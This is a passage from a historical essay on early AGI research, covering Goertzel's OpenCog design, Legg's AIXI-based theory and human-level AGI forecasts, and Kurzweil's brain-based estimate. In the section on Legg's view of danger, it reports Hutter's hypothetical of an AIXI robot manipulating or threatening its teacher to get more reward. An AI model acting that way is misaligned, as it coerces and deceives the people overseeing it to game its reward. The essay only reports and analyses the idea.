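The central component was the Atomspace, a memory made of nodes and links, both of which Goertzel calls "atoms". A node might stand for a ball, a dog or the act of grabbing. A link in an ordinary graph joins two nodes, but an Atomspace link can join any number of nodes and can also point to another link. This lets the Atomspace store thoughts about other thoughts. For example, "The ball is under the sofa" is a link between the ball and the sofa, and "Anna believes the ball is under the sofa" is a link from Anna to that link.

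Atoms also carry numbers, including a strength, which is roughly a probability, and a confidence, which reflects how much evidence supports that strength. A simple rule for confidence is n / (n + k), where n is the number of observations and a larger k makes the system more cautious. With k at 10, five observations give a confidence of 0.33 and ninety give 0.9. A system may give the claim "balls roll" a strength of 1 after seeing either one ball roll or ninety, but it has much more reason to rely on the claim after ninety.

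The Atomspace also stores programs. A procedure for fetching a ball is a group of linked atoms, so a process that searches or rewrites facts can also search or rewrite procedures. This was a step towards the "seed AI" that the Singularity Institute had once set out to build.

### Reasoning with probabilities

Probabilistic logic networks (PLN) drew conclusions from the atoms. Suppose the system knows how often things its owner throws are balls, and how often balls roll under furniture. It wants to know how likely a thrown object is to roll under furniture. The rule is ordinary probability:

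P(C | A) = P(B | A) · P(C | B) + (1 − P(B | A)) · P(C | not B)

Here A is "thrown by the owner", B is "a ball" and C is "rolls under furniture". The last term comes from the overall frequencies:

P(C | not B) = (P(C) − P(B) · P(C | B)) / (1 − P(B))

If 80 per cent of thrown things are balls, 70 per cent of balls roll under furniture, 10 per cent of all objects are balls, and 10 per cent of all objects roll under furniture, then the share of non-balls that roll under furniture is (0.1 − 0.07) / 0.9, or about 0.03. The estimated share of thrown things that roll under furniture is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.03, or about 0.57.

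The shortcut here is to assume that once the system knows whether something is a ball, learning that somebody threw it makes no difference to whether it rolls. That is false in this example, since thrown balls roll more than balls on a shelf. A reasoner has to make assumptions like this because it will never have measured every combination of conditions. But each step adds some error, and a long chain can add a lot.

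Choosing which inference steps to take is harder. A thousand statements give a million ordered pairs to try combining, and most of the resulting conclusions will be true but useless. Each conclusion can then be combined with other statements to produce more.

### Searching for programs

Logic is an awkward way to learn a skill, so OpenCog learned skills with MOSES (meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search), which Moshe Looks had developed in his doctoral work. MOSES borrows from evolution by starting with a simple program, making many variants, scoring them on the task and building on the best.

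Ordinary evolutionary programming wastes much of its effort because many programs that look different do the same thing. A program that turns left, turns right and then walks forward does the same thing as one that just walks forward. MOSES first rewrites each program in a standard, simplified form, then varies the parts where a change would make a difference. It also looks for statistical patterns in the good variants, such as two settings that work only in combination, and uses these to choose what to try next. It runs several searches from different starting programs to reduce the risk of getting stuck with a mediocre one.

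The number of possible programs still grows quickly with length. If a virtual dog has ten basic actions, there are 10,000 sequences of four actions and 100,000 sequences of five.

### Attention as money

Neither method can process everything at once, so OpenCog used a system called economic attention allocation to set priorities. It gave each atom a short-term importance, which governed how much processing the atom got now, and a long-term importance, which governed whether it was worth keeping in memory. Both worked like currencies in limited supply. Atoms gained importance by helping the system reach its goals, and lost some as rent while in the focus of attention. An atom that gained none drifted out of focus, and the system might eventually delete it.

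The neural part was how importance spread. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one brain cell repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them strengthens. OpenCog's "Hebbian links" apply a similar rule to atoms, which gives the system a crude memory by association. If the ball and the sofa are often in focus together, the link between them grows stronger, and attention to the ball will raise the importance of the sofa.

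### Fetching a ball

One task shows how Goertzel meant the parts to work together. In a virtual world, a player throws a ball and tells a dog to fetch it. The dog has watched another character fetch a ball a few times, but this time the ball has rolled out of sight.

1. The game passes the dog a description of the scene, and the software stores it as atoms: the player, the ball, the throw and the direction the ball went.
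2. The goal of pleasing the player sends importance to the ball. Some of it spreads over Hebbian links to the sofa, because the dog has often seen the two together.
3. MOSES looks for a program that reproduces what the other character did. It finds "go to the ball, grab it, go to the player, drop it".
4. The program fails because there is no visible ball to go to. Small variations fail in the same way, so their scores don't show MOSES which changes are improvements.
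5. PLN takes the facts in focus. If there are 20 of these rather than 1,000, it has 400 ordered pairs to consider instead of a million. It concludes that the ball has probably rolled under furniture, and the sofa is the nearest piece.
6. MOSES resumes with "go to the sofa" and "look underneath" as the first two steps. Of the 100,000 programs with five steps, only 1,000 begin this way, and one of them ends with grabbing the ball, going to the player and dropping it.
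7. The system stores the program, and PLN can estimate whether it would also work for a stick.

The numbers are illustrative, and the virtual world makes the problem much easier because it supplies the dog with the fact that there is a sofa. A robot would have to work that out from a camera image, which in 2008 was among the hardest problems in AI.

### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel calls the relationship in steps 4 to 6 "cognitive synergy". He argues that a general intelligence needs different kinds of memory for facts, for skills, for sensations and episodes, for what deserves attention, and for goals. Each kind has its own learning methods, and each method runs into too many possibilities to search. He proposes that a general intelligence can work on feasible hardware if the methods help each other when this happens.

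Goertzel (2018), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, tries to make this exact. He defines what it means for a process to be "stuck", and describes synergy as an inequality between the costs of different routes to a result. In simplified form it is:

cost of translating the problem from A to B + cost of working on it in B + cost of translating the result back to A < cost of carrying on in A

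In the fetching example, suppose that continuing the search means trying 100,000 programs. Translating the problem into logic, reasoning about it and translating the answer back might take as much computing as 5,000 trials and leave 1,000 programs to try. The total would then be equivalent to 6,000 trials instead of 100,000.

But the inequality may not hold. Translation may take too much computation or lose the detail that mattered. The logic might also face its own combinatorial explosion at the same time, perhaps because the dog knows many facts about furniture. Goertzel's claim depends on different methods usually getting stuck on different things. The formula sets out what would have to be true, but can't show that it is. He presented the paper as a small, hopeful step towards proving theorems about synergy and general intelligence, and towards measuring how much synergy a given design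 has. Ten years after OpenCog's release, its central idea still lacked those theorems and measurements.

### How much came from the brain

Goertzel borrowed only the brain's division of labour, and took the methods themselves from several other fields.

| Part | Its job | Where the method came from |
|---|---|---|
| Atomspace | Shared memory | Graph theory and knowledge representation |
| PLN | Reasoning about facts | Logic and probability theory |
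| MOSES | Learning skills | Evolutionary search and statistics |
| Attention allocation | Choosing what to process | Economics, with Hebbian learning |
| Deep-learning perception | Recognising what the senses deliver | Neural-style hierarchies |

Neural-style learning therefore played a peripheral role, in attention and perception, while logic and program search were central. Goertzel and his colleagues say the newest version likewise draws heavily on human cognitive science but does not try to copy the human mind or brain in detail. They consider this an advantage because the system need not share human limits.

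Goertzel took an interest in deep learning before most AGI researchers did. In 2011 he proposed joining a deep-learning vision system to PLN, OpenCog's logic system, by placing a third network between them, because a deep network represents a picture as a large set of numbers, while PLN needs separate statements such as "this is a ball".

Goertzel, Ted Sanders and Jade O'Neill tried to connect a vision system to PLN in 2013. They showed images of typed letters to DeSTIN, a layered learning system that Itamar Arel had designed, and searched its internal states for recurring patterns. They then gave PLN the relationships between those patterns and the images as facts to reason from. The demonstration was small, and its images were far simpler than the photographs that Krizhevsky's network had sorted the year before. The two systems also learned separately. If PLN reached a wrong conclusion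 because DeSTIN had missed something, DeSTIN did not learn from the error, whereas backpropagation would have passed the correction back to it.

### Goertzel on reinforcement learning

Hibbard treated reinforcement learning as the framework for the whole of intelligence. Goertzel, who questioned it on his blog in 2009, has used it mainly as a starting point. His 2018 paper begins with the standard model, written as a history of actions (a), observations (o) and rewards (r):

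a₁ o₁ r₁ a₂ o₂ r₂ …

He then adds goals (g) and internal mental acts, which he calls "cognits" (c):

c₁ a₁ o₁ g₁ r₁ c₂ a₂ o₂ g₂ r₂ …

In this model a goal is a rule that takes the history so far and returns a reward. For a dog with the goal of fetching, the rule might return 1 whenever the history includes the ball arriving at the player's feet. The dog can work this out for itself without waiting for a pat on the head. The mental acts matter because the plain model doesn't describe how an agent reaches its decisions. Goertzel thought that nobody could say much about intelligence under limited computing power without describing this process, and he put most of his effort into it.

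In the early 1990s Goertzel defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. The philosopher David Weinbaum, also known as Weaver, later persuaded him that goals were not the core of it. Weinbaum saw an intelligent system as a self-organising network that may take up a goal, pursue it for a time and then drop it. Goertzel said that this matched his own experience of setting and abandoning goals. The view is plausible as a description of people, but it fits badly with Friendly AI, which depends on the good goals lasting.

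Goertzel does not claim to have shown that such a system would turn out well. He told Shapira that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even if it started off "kind of nasty", but that he hadn't quite managed to convince himself of this yet.

### What the systems did

Goertzel's group had some practical results. Webmind's text analysis found correlations between news trends and financial market movements. Goertzel reported that its forecasts did well, but he found it nearly impossible to convince customers. Novamente led to research papers and what Goertzel and his colleagues called "some limited practical deployments", mostly in language processing and signal analysis. In 2008 the group also described virtual dogs that learned simple tricks in the online world Second Life from a teacher's demonstrations and praise.

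These results show that some of the parts worked. The market predictor that Webmind tried to sell did not use the full AI engine, because the team found that a simpler system was enough. A test of synergy would compare the full system with a version whose parts could not help each other, and see whether the full system pulled ahead as the tasks got harder. It would then repeat the comparison with more knowledge and computing power, since the combinatorial explosions that synergy is meant to limit are worst at scale. Neither the market forecasts nor the virtual dogs tested this, and the lack of such a demonstration is the main criticism of Goertzel's design.

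He replies that synergy appears late, so a system with most of its pieces may do little better than one with a few, and weak early results are poor evidence about the finished design. He also blames the engineering. The 1994 prototype ran out of memory, Webmind was hundreds of times too slow, and OpenCog was hard to scale and hard to use.

This argument has some merit. Neural networks also looked unpromising for years, and faster hardware helped change that. But researchers could measure their progress along the way, for example by error rates on handwritten digits, which fell as the methods improved. If synergy appears only in a nearly complete system, a good design and a bad one look much the same for decades, and investors and colleagues have to rely on Goertzel's confidence. In the early 1990s he had wondered whether his prototypes lacked scale or had some fundamental problem. The later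 systems didn't settle the question, because none became fast enough to test this.

### Hyperon

By about 2020 some of OpenCog's developers wanted to start again. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected OpenCog to Torch, a standard deep-learning library, and found the combination inefficient because OpenCog was considerably slower than neural-network software, especially on graphics cards. The group decided to rewrite nearly all of the system as OpenCog Hyperon.

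Hyperon keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language called MeTTa. In the 1990s, Goertzel had concluded that AGI researchers should resist the temptation to invent a language, because those who gave in tended to spend their careers on languages. He changed his mind because his group now had years of prototypes and knew what it wanted a language to express.

MeTTa works by matching patterns. Potapov's example stores the facts that Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot. The query "*x* is a robot" finds the matching fact and replaces *x* with Sophia. Because MeTTa programs are stored in the same memory as the facts, a query can also match part of a program, and a program can rewrite other programs or itself. Potapov argued that a new language was needed because the system would be unable to reason about code written in Python, the usual choice for AI work.

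The design is still a hybrid. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange whose news page is a weak source on software, reported that the plan still included MOSES and attention allocation, along with newer parts for compressing patterns and breaking up large tasks. It also reported pilot projects by 2025 in games, bioinformatics, mathematical tools and social robotics. At that year's AGI conference in Reykjavik, Goertzel's *OpenCog Hyperon* (2025) presented the system as a practical path to beneficial AGI. The ASI Alliance, a group of decentralised-AI projects that he leads, quotes him as saying that the Atomspace and MeTTa are now extremely fast and scalable, though the framework still needs work.

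If that speed holds up in independent use, slowness will no longer be an excuse, as it was for every earlier version, and Hyperon could be given the kind of test that OpenCog never had. Progress so far consists of announcements about infrastructure and pilots, which don't show whether the parts help each other when one gets stuck.

Language models have not changed Goertzel's mind about the architecture. In 2023 he and his colleagues wrote that simple designs, such as current language models or anything centred on them, would not produce human-level AGI. AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026) quotes him as saying that "serious AGI researchers" understand that scaling such models won't reach full human-level AGI. That is too sweeping, since some people who run the laboratories building the most capable systems disagree. He is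 still optimistic about timing. He called progress remarkable and "a bit dizzying", said that major breakthroughs may be close, and gave Shapira 2029 as his date for AGI.

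## Shane Legg's forecast and the neuroscience behind it

Legg, who had worked on Goertzel's software at Webmind, went back to university in 2003 and wrote his doctorate on a mathematical theory of perfect intelligence, which described a machine nobody could build. By the end of 2009 he was working among neuroscientists in London and forecasting human-level AGI for about 2025. He now thought the brain offered the best clues to a design that would run on real computers.

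### AIXI

The theory came from Marcus Hutter, Legg's supervisor. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, traced it back to Ray Solomonoff, who worked out in the 1960s an ideal way to predict a sequence. The predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and trusts short programs more than long ones. In the late 1990s Hutter extended this from predicting to acting. He called the resulting agent AIXI, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote it out in one line:

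aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers only the programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The symbols mean the following:

- k is the current step and m is the last step of the agent's life.
- a is an action, o is an observation such as a camera image, and r is a reward.
- q is a program that might be generating everything the agent sees. U is the computer that runs it, so U(q, a₁…aₘ) is what the agent would observe and receive if q were the real world and it took those actions.
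- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight, 2^(−ℓ(q)).
- Σ adds up over everything that might happen next, and max picks the best action at each later step. "Arg max" means that AIXI takes the action with the highest total.

AIXI learns by discarding programs that conflict with its observations. Suppose it looks one step ahead and only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. If the shorter program is right, lever A gives a reward of 1 and lever B gives nothing. If the longer one is right, B gives 10 and A gives nothing. The expected reward is 0.89 for A and 1.11 for B, so AIXI pulls B. If B gives nothing, AIXI discards the longer program and pulls A from then on.

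Hutter proved that no other agent can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. But an agent can meet this standard and still do badly in many environments. Legg noted that fast convergence to the best behaviour was impossible in some settings and unproven in others. The larger problem is that AIXI has to consider every possible program. A computer can get closer and closer to AIXI's choice but can't determine when it has reached it.

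Researchers could still build cut-down versions. The best of these by 2012, MC-AIXI-CTW, used a data-compression method to predict what would happen next and a search method from computer Go to choose its moves. It learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a very simple form of poker by trial and error, without anyone giving it the rules. Hutter thought it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm learned the hundreds of other arcade games from the 1980s in the same way.

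### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter also turned the theory into a measure of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they went through psychologists' definitions and settled on one of their own: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ ∈ E) 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ (capital upsilon) is the score of the agent π. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in one of these environments, μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The score is therefore an average over every environment in E, with simpler ones counting for more.

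Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter took this as a sign that people already see a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence.

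In a made-up example, a simple guessing game has a complexity of 5 bits and chess has a complexity of 20, so their weights are 1/32 and about one in a million. An agent that plays perfect chess and fails at everything else scores about 0.000001. An agent that earns a tenth of the possible reward in the guessing game scores about 0.003, which is more than 3,000 times as high. This weighting is why *Universal Intelligence* ranks IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learner that remembers which actions have paid off before and repeats them nine times out of ten.

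The choice of weights is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language used to define K. Legg and Hutter replied that switching languages changes K by at most a constant, which is small for any reasonable choice. But a constant of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two agents.

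Legg and Hutter also did not know how a person would score on the measure. They thought people would do well in very simple environments, but that some existing learning programs might not be far behind, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. The theory therefore gave Legg no definition of "human level" for his forecast. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg, by then at DeepMind, and Veness worked on a version that researchers could run as a test, because they thought the field had no reliable way to measure its progress.

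### From the theory to the cortex

The thesis contains a reason to doubt that anyone would reach AGI by scaling down AIXI. Legg proved that no program can learn to predict every sequence that a computer could generate. Even a program that predicted all such sequences up to a moderate complexity would have to be very complex itself, and beyond a certain complexity mathematicians could not prove that such a program works. So although an elegant theory of general intelligence was possible, any short, practical algorithm based on it would have to give up some generality.

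A more practical chapter dealt with temporal-difference learning, in which a programmer normally has to find a good learning rate, α, by trial and error. Starting from Hutter's handwritten notes, Legg tested a formula that sets this rate automatically. In one test, a program had to cross a 7-by-10 grid while a "wind" pushed it off course. The new method ended with more reward than a standard one that Legg had worked hard to tune, though it took 1.7 times as much computing per step. The test problems were tiny, but they gave Legg hands-on experience with this kind of learning before he met it again in neuroscience.

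In the last chapter, Legg discussed three routes to intelligent machines. One was to scale down theories such as AIXI, which he thought needed a breakthrough that nobody could predict. Another was artificial evolution, using his intelligence measure to select which programs survived. The third, which he discussed in most detail, was the brain, particularly the neocortex, the part of the cortex that handles vision, language, planning and logical thought.

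The neocortex has nearly the same six-layered structure everywhere, although its regions do very different jobs. Many neuroscientists inferred that every region runs the same learning process and that the differences between regions come from the input each one receives. Legg cited an experiment in which researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that visual signals went to the hearing region and sounds went to the visual region. Each region learned to process its new input. In people blind from birth, visual areas may help with reading Braille.

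This was probably the best reason in neuroscience for favoring learning systems. If one process can learn to see, hear and speak, a designer may need one good learning algorithm instead of a separate program for every skill. The ferret result supports the idea that cortex adapts to its input, but gives little information about how. Legg accepted that the wiring under a microscope looked about as comprehensible as "an ocean of tangled spaghetti".

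He also made a rough estimate of the brain's computing power. The cortex has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, and a neuron can fire about 100 times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer in 2008 performed 10¹⁵. If the estimate was 100 times too low, he wrote, a large enough machine would be ten years away.

In his thesis, Legg argued only that nobody could be sure all of these routes would fail, and that this was enough reason to start preparing. He did not estimate the probability that any of them would succeed.

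When Legg finished, he won the Singularity Institute prize, which Hutter links to the universal intelligence measure. According to the Oxford Martin School, he also won a research grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation. He then took a post at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London under Peter Dayan, one of the researchers behind the dopamine finding. Upcoming's outline of *Machine Super Intelligence*, a talk Legg gave while he was there, covers the definition of intelligence, then AIXI, then whether we can learn anything useful from the brain for building an AI.

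### The argument of December 2009

By the end of 2009 Legg's answer was yes. He made the case in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his yearly review of his predictions, and it runs as follows:

1. Computing power will not be what prevents AGI.
2. Neuroscientists already have a good idea of how the brain learns from reward.
3. They don't understand the cortex, and won't in time to help.
4. Within about ten years, machine-learning researchers will have models that can do the cortex's job.

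Legg plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years and extended the line to about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. The 2020 figure is 100 times his estimate for the brain, which allows for a large error in that estimate. But few AI researchers would have a supercomputer to themselves, and a desktop computer with two good graphics cards reached about 10¹³, a thousandth of the brain estimate. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), a blog post about the forecast, reported that machines of 10¹⁸ would be commonplace by 2020, without distinguishing supercomputers from ordinary computers.

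A reader asked Legg how hardware could match a brain that runs on 30 watts. Legg replied that a chip's energy use rises with the square of its speed. If each processor runs 10 times slower, 100 times as many can run on the same energy, and together they do 10 times as much work if the task splits into many small parts. Brains use huge numbers of slow parts, and graphics cards were moving toward the same design.

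Legg described the brain as a whole as "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", with a layered system for perception and action, finer control of the timing of movements, and a reinforcement-learning system underneath. He listed features of the reinforcement-learning system that an engineer would recognise, including extra rewards for informative cues, ways to track uncertainty, and something that seemed to reward forming new concepts. When he asked leading experts whether they would understand this system within ten years, they said they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked.

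Legg said it was still unclear which version of temporal-difference learning the brain uses. Suppose a rat reaches a fork where the left path is worth 10 and the right path 2, and it goes right out of curiosity. The rat has to update the value of the step that brought it to the fork. In Sarsa it uses 2, the value of the path it took, while in Q-learning it uses 10, the value of the best path available. In a third version, actor-critic, one part learns how good each situation is, another learns which actions to prefer, and the same error trains both. Legg had seen evidence for all three and expected the answer to become clear in about a year.

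This was a detail for an engineer, since all three versions work in software. Legg cared that the brain used this family of methods at all. He told a reader that the space in which a working design must lie shrinks exponentially with each such hint. If each hint halves the number of possible designs, ten independent hints reduce it to about a thousandth. This is a good argument for searching near the brain, but it doesn't show that the remaining space is small enough to search. The hints also all concerned reward learning, the part of the problem that engineers already had methods for.

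Legg called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack". He expected researchers to have much better wiring diagrams of it soon, but didn't think these would be very enlightening by themselves. Recordings of the cortex at work would help more, but instruments could make them only crudely, and researchers would still have to interpret them. He concluded that research on the cortex would probably be of little use to AGI for at least five years.

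So he looked for a substitute. He guessed that by about 2019 machine-learning research would produce "sufficiently powerful hierarchical temporal generative models". "Hierarchical" means that the model builds complex ideas out of simpler ones, as a face is built out of edges. "Temporal" means that it handles things that unfold over time, such as speech. A generative model can produce examples like those it has learned from, so it can predict what it is about to see or hear. Besides deep belief networks, Legg named several lines of work that might lead there:

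- Temporal graphical models represent how the probabilities of different events depend on each other from one moment to the next.
- Liquid computation feeds a signal into a fixed tangle of connections, where it echoes for a while, and trains only the part that reads the result.
- Slow feature analysis looks for whatever changes slowly in a stream of data. The pixels in a film of a walking dog change constantly, but the fact that there is a dog does not.

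Legg presented this step as a guess and did not point to any existing model with all the properties he wanted, but his forecast depends on this step more than any other. If the substitute for cortex arrived by 2019, about six years would remain to join it to a reinforcement learner and reach human level by 2025. He did not estimate how long joining them would take or how likely the parts were to work together, the problem Goertzel had been struggling with for a decade.

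### Where the date came from

Legg put the most likely year (the mode) for "roughly human level AGI" at 2025. His mean was 2028, because he gave enough probability to the 2030s to raise the average. His 90 per cent range ran from 2018 to 2036. Al Fin reported this as a prediction for "around the year 2025 to 2028", but those dates are the mode and mean of one distribution, not the ends of a range.

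Legg predicted that sceptics would deny human-level AGI when it came, but he did not say how he would recognise it himself. In 2011 he called "human level" a rather vague term, since a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others. The nearest he came to a test was to say that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw sensory input and apply what it had learned from one game to another.

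Legg wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years, so he had chosen the date long before he arrived at the Gatsby Unit, and the neuroscience did not produce it. The later mean came from setting out his beliefs more carefully, and he said he had not grown more pessimistic. What he learned about the brain could still have raised his confidence in the date, and he wrote that it had clarified his thinking. But a forecast that stays on the same year through a decade of new evidence is only loosely connected to that evidence. It is unclear from the post whether Legg judged well from the start or fitted each year's news to a number he already had.

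### Carl Shulman's objection

Shulman, the first to comment, questioned the 90 per cent range. He doubted that most people with Legg's ability and knowledge would give such similar dates. If they disagreed with Legg, he needed a good explanation of why before he could be so sure.

This objection applies even if Legg's argument contains no errors. Suppose Legg gives a 90 per cent chance that AGI arrives between 2018 and 2036, and an equally capable colleague gives 20 per cent. An outsider with no reason to trust one more than the other might average the two and get 55 per cent. Legg could reasonably stay near 90 per cent only if he knew something the colleague did not, or had found a mistake in the colleague's reasoning.

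Legg answered that he did know something. He said that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and also thought about the growth of computing power. The few he had asked gave dates roughly like his. He admitted that this group was probably biased, both in whom he had asked and in who chooses to study all three subjects.

Shulman then brought up Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT scientist who disagreed, objecting most to the 90 per cent. Legg hoped Tenenbaum was right but discounted his view because it came from cognitive science, the study of how people think, which Legg considered unlikely to help. Asked why, he said he hadn't had much exposure to the subject, and that he had found the examples of good work people once sent him shaky and speculative, "almost like philosophy". He thought the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

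That is a weak reason to dismiss the best-qualified critic in the discussion. Shulman asked about the date, and Legg could be overconfident about that even if he is right about the best place to look for algorithms.

His evidence was also hard for others to check. One reader had gone through a fair number of neuroscience papers the year before and found nothing distinctly useful for AGI. Legg said the relevant findings were scattered, often in parts of papers or single sections of books. Some Gatsby colleagues had suggested that he gather them in a 20-page article, but he had too much else to do. A writer on the Foresight Institute's site generally agreed with his analysis and predictions, and a commenter, Tim Tyler, pointed out that his own October 2008 estimate gave the same year as Legg's. Both already took the idea of early AGI seriously, so their agreement does little to answer Shulman.

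### The numbers of 2011

In a 2011 interview about the risks of AI, Legg put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe stopped progress. On 31 December that year, he wrote that he was again leaving his prediction unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war".

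He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" sooner, within eight years (by the end of 2019). It would have basic vision, hearing, movement control and language, essentially all learned rather than programmed in, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

A log-normal distribution is a lopsided bell curve. It starts at zero, rises quickly to a peak and has a long tail on the right, which suits a question such as how many years something will take. Two numbers fix its shape: the median M, which has half the probability on each side, and the spread s. The mode and the mean follow from these:

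mode = M · e^(−s²)

mean = M · e^(s²/2)

Counting from the end of 2011, Legg's mode is 13 years away and his mean 16. Dividing the second formula by the first gives:

16 / 13 = e^(1.5 s²), so s² = ln(1.231) / 1.5 = 0.138 and s = 0.372

M = 16 / e^(0.069) = 14.9 years

The median therefore falls just before 2027. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a log-normal distribution are M · e^(−1.28 s) and M · e^(1.28 s), which here come to 9.3 and 24.1 years, or about 2021 and 2036.

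| Legg's statement in 2011 | 10 per cent by | 50 per cent by | 90 per cent by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Log-normal, worked out from his mode and mean | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 |

The two forecasts have similar middle dates but different ranges. The central 80 per cent of the probability covers 32 years in the interview forecast and 15 in the log-normal. Under the log-normal, the chance of AGI by 2018 is only 1 or 2 per cent and the chance that it comes after 2050 is below 1 per cent, whereas Legg gave each 10 per cent in the interview. Both forecasts exclude catastrophes, so their conditions can't explain the difference.

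No log-normal curve closely fits both the interview's three dates and a mode of 2025 with a mean of 2028. A curve that passes close to the three dates peaks around 2021 and has a mean of about 2033. A mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028 imply a narrower range, because a small gap between the mode and mean of a log-normal curve requires a short tail.

Legg's December forecast is much closer to his 2009 forecast than to the interview. The shortest range of years that holds 90 per cent of the log-normal distribution runs from about 2019 to 2037, compared with 2018 to 2036 in 2009. The first two dates in the interview, 2018 and 2028, also appear in the 2009 forecast, as the bottom of the 90 per cent range and the mean. Legg may have reused them when the interviewer asked for 10 and 50 per cent points, though nothing he wrote confirms it.

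The mismatch shows that Legg was firm about the middle of his forecast but much less settled about its width, which matters to anyone planning for AGI to take longer than expected. The December curve gives a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives after 2036, while a curve through the interview's dates gives closer to 30 per cent. Shulman had objected to this part of the forecast. The interview's wider range partly addresses his objection, but Legg went back to the narrow one when he next stated his prediction.

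### What Legg thought of the danger

Legg took the risk seriously throughout. In his thesis he followed the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Legg argued that societies would need to start on the moral questions raised by machine intelligence long before it looked imminent, because they work out such questions slowly and had argued for centuries over racial and sexual equality. He described the Singularity Institute as perhaps the leading organisation working on the problem, though he noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals.

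AIXI, the agent Legg had studied, gives some idea of what might go wrong. Hutter imagined a robot with AIXI for a brain and a human teacher who hands out part of its reward. He thought the robot would be likely to manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more. He left open whether pure reward maximisers would be friendly, psychopathic or murderous, but thought that AIXI's formula at least allowed mathematicians to study the question.

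In the 2011 interview Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said it depended on the period. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he said, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

The question that produced this figure was about badly built AI, and Legg did not say whether his answer assumed that condition or gave the overall chance. The two probabilities would be very different unless bad design were almost certain. He thought prolonged human suffering was unlikely either way, since a superintelligent machine that set out to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently.

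Legg expected that the people who had built a human-level system, and understood how it worked, would scale it up to something well beyond human ability. After that the machine would probably improve itself. He thought this could go very quickly, or could stall because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power.

The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg saw a "chicken and egg" problem: it was hard to make a human-level machine safe in advance when nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how such a machine would work. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying early, but that abstract analysis would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI. One reader objected that researchers can study a range of designs and check which are safe without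 building any.

Legg wanted much more money for work on the risks, but he thought money alone might do little good or even make things worse. He saw the main obstacle as cultural, and expected the subject to stay on the fringe until people believed human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes. He was not sure wider concern would help. By the time mainstream researchers started to worry, he said, large companies or governments might be secretly panicking, which could start an arms race.

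## Others who looked to the brain: Kurzweil, brain emulation and Jacob Cannell

Legg looked to neuroscience for clues and expected most of the progress toward AGI to come from machine learning. Others in and around the same community thought AGI would be modeled far more closely on the brain. Some of them predicted dates close to his, but their predictions depended on different advances.

### Kurzweil's date of 2029

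Ray Kurzweil was the best known of them and a star of the Singularity Institute's Summits. The host of the 2009 Summit introduced him as the reason everyone was there, according to the journal *The New Atlantis*. Stephen Baker noted in *Singularity*, his report from the 2010 Summit, that Kurzweil expected computers to surpass people in intelligence in about 2029.

Kurzweil expected researchers to reach AGI by reverse-engineering the brain one region at a time. They would work out what each region does with its inputs, write a program that does the same, and connect the programs as the brain connects the regions. This requires less detail than whole-brain emulation, since a program for the visual cortex would not have to track every cell in it, but it does require a theory of every region, including the cortex. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is only a year later than Legg's mean of 2028, but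 slow progress on understanding the cortex would undermine only Kurzweil's, because Legg was relying on machine learning to supply a substitute.

Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power was a single multiplication:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

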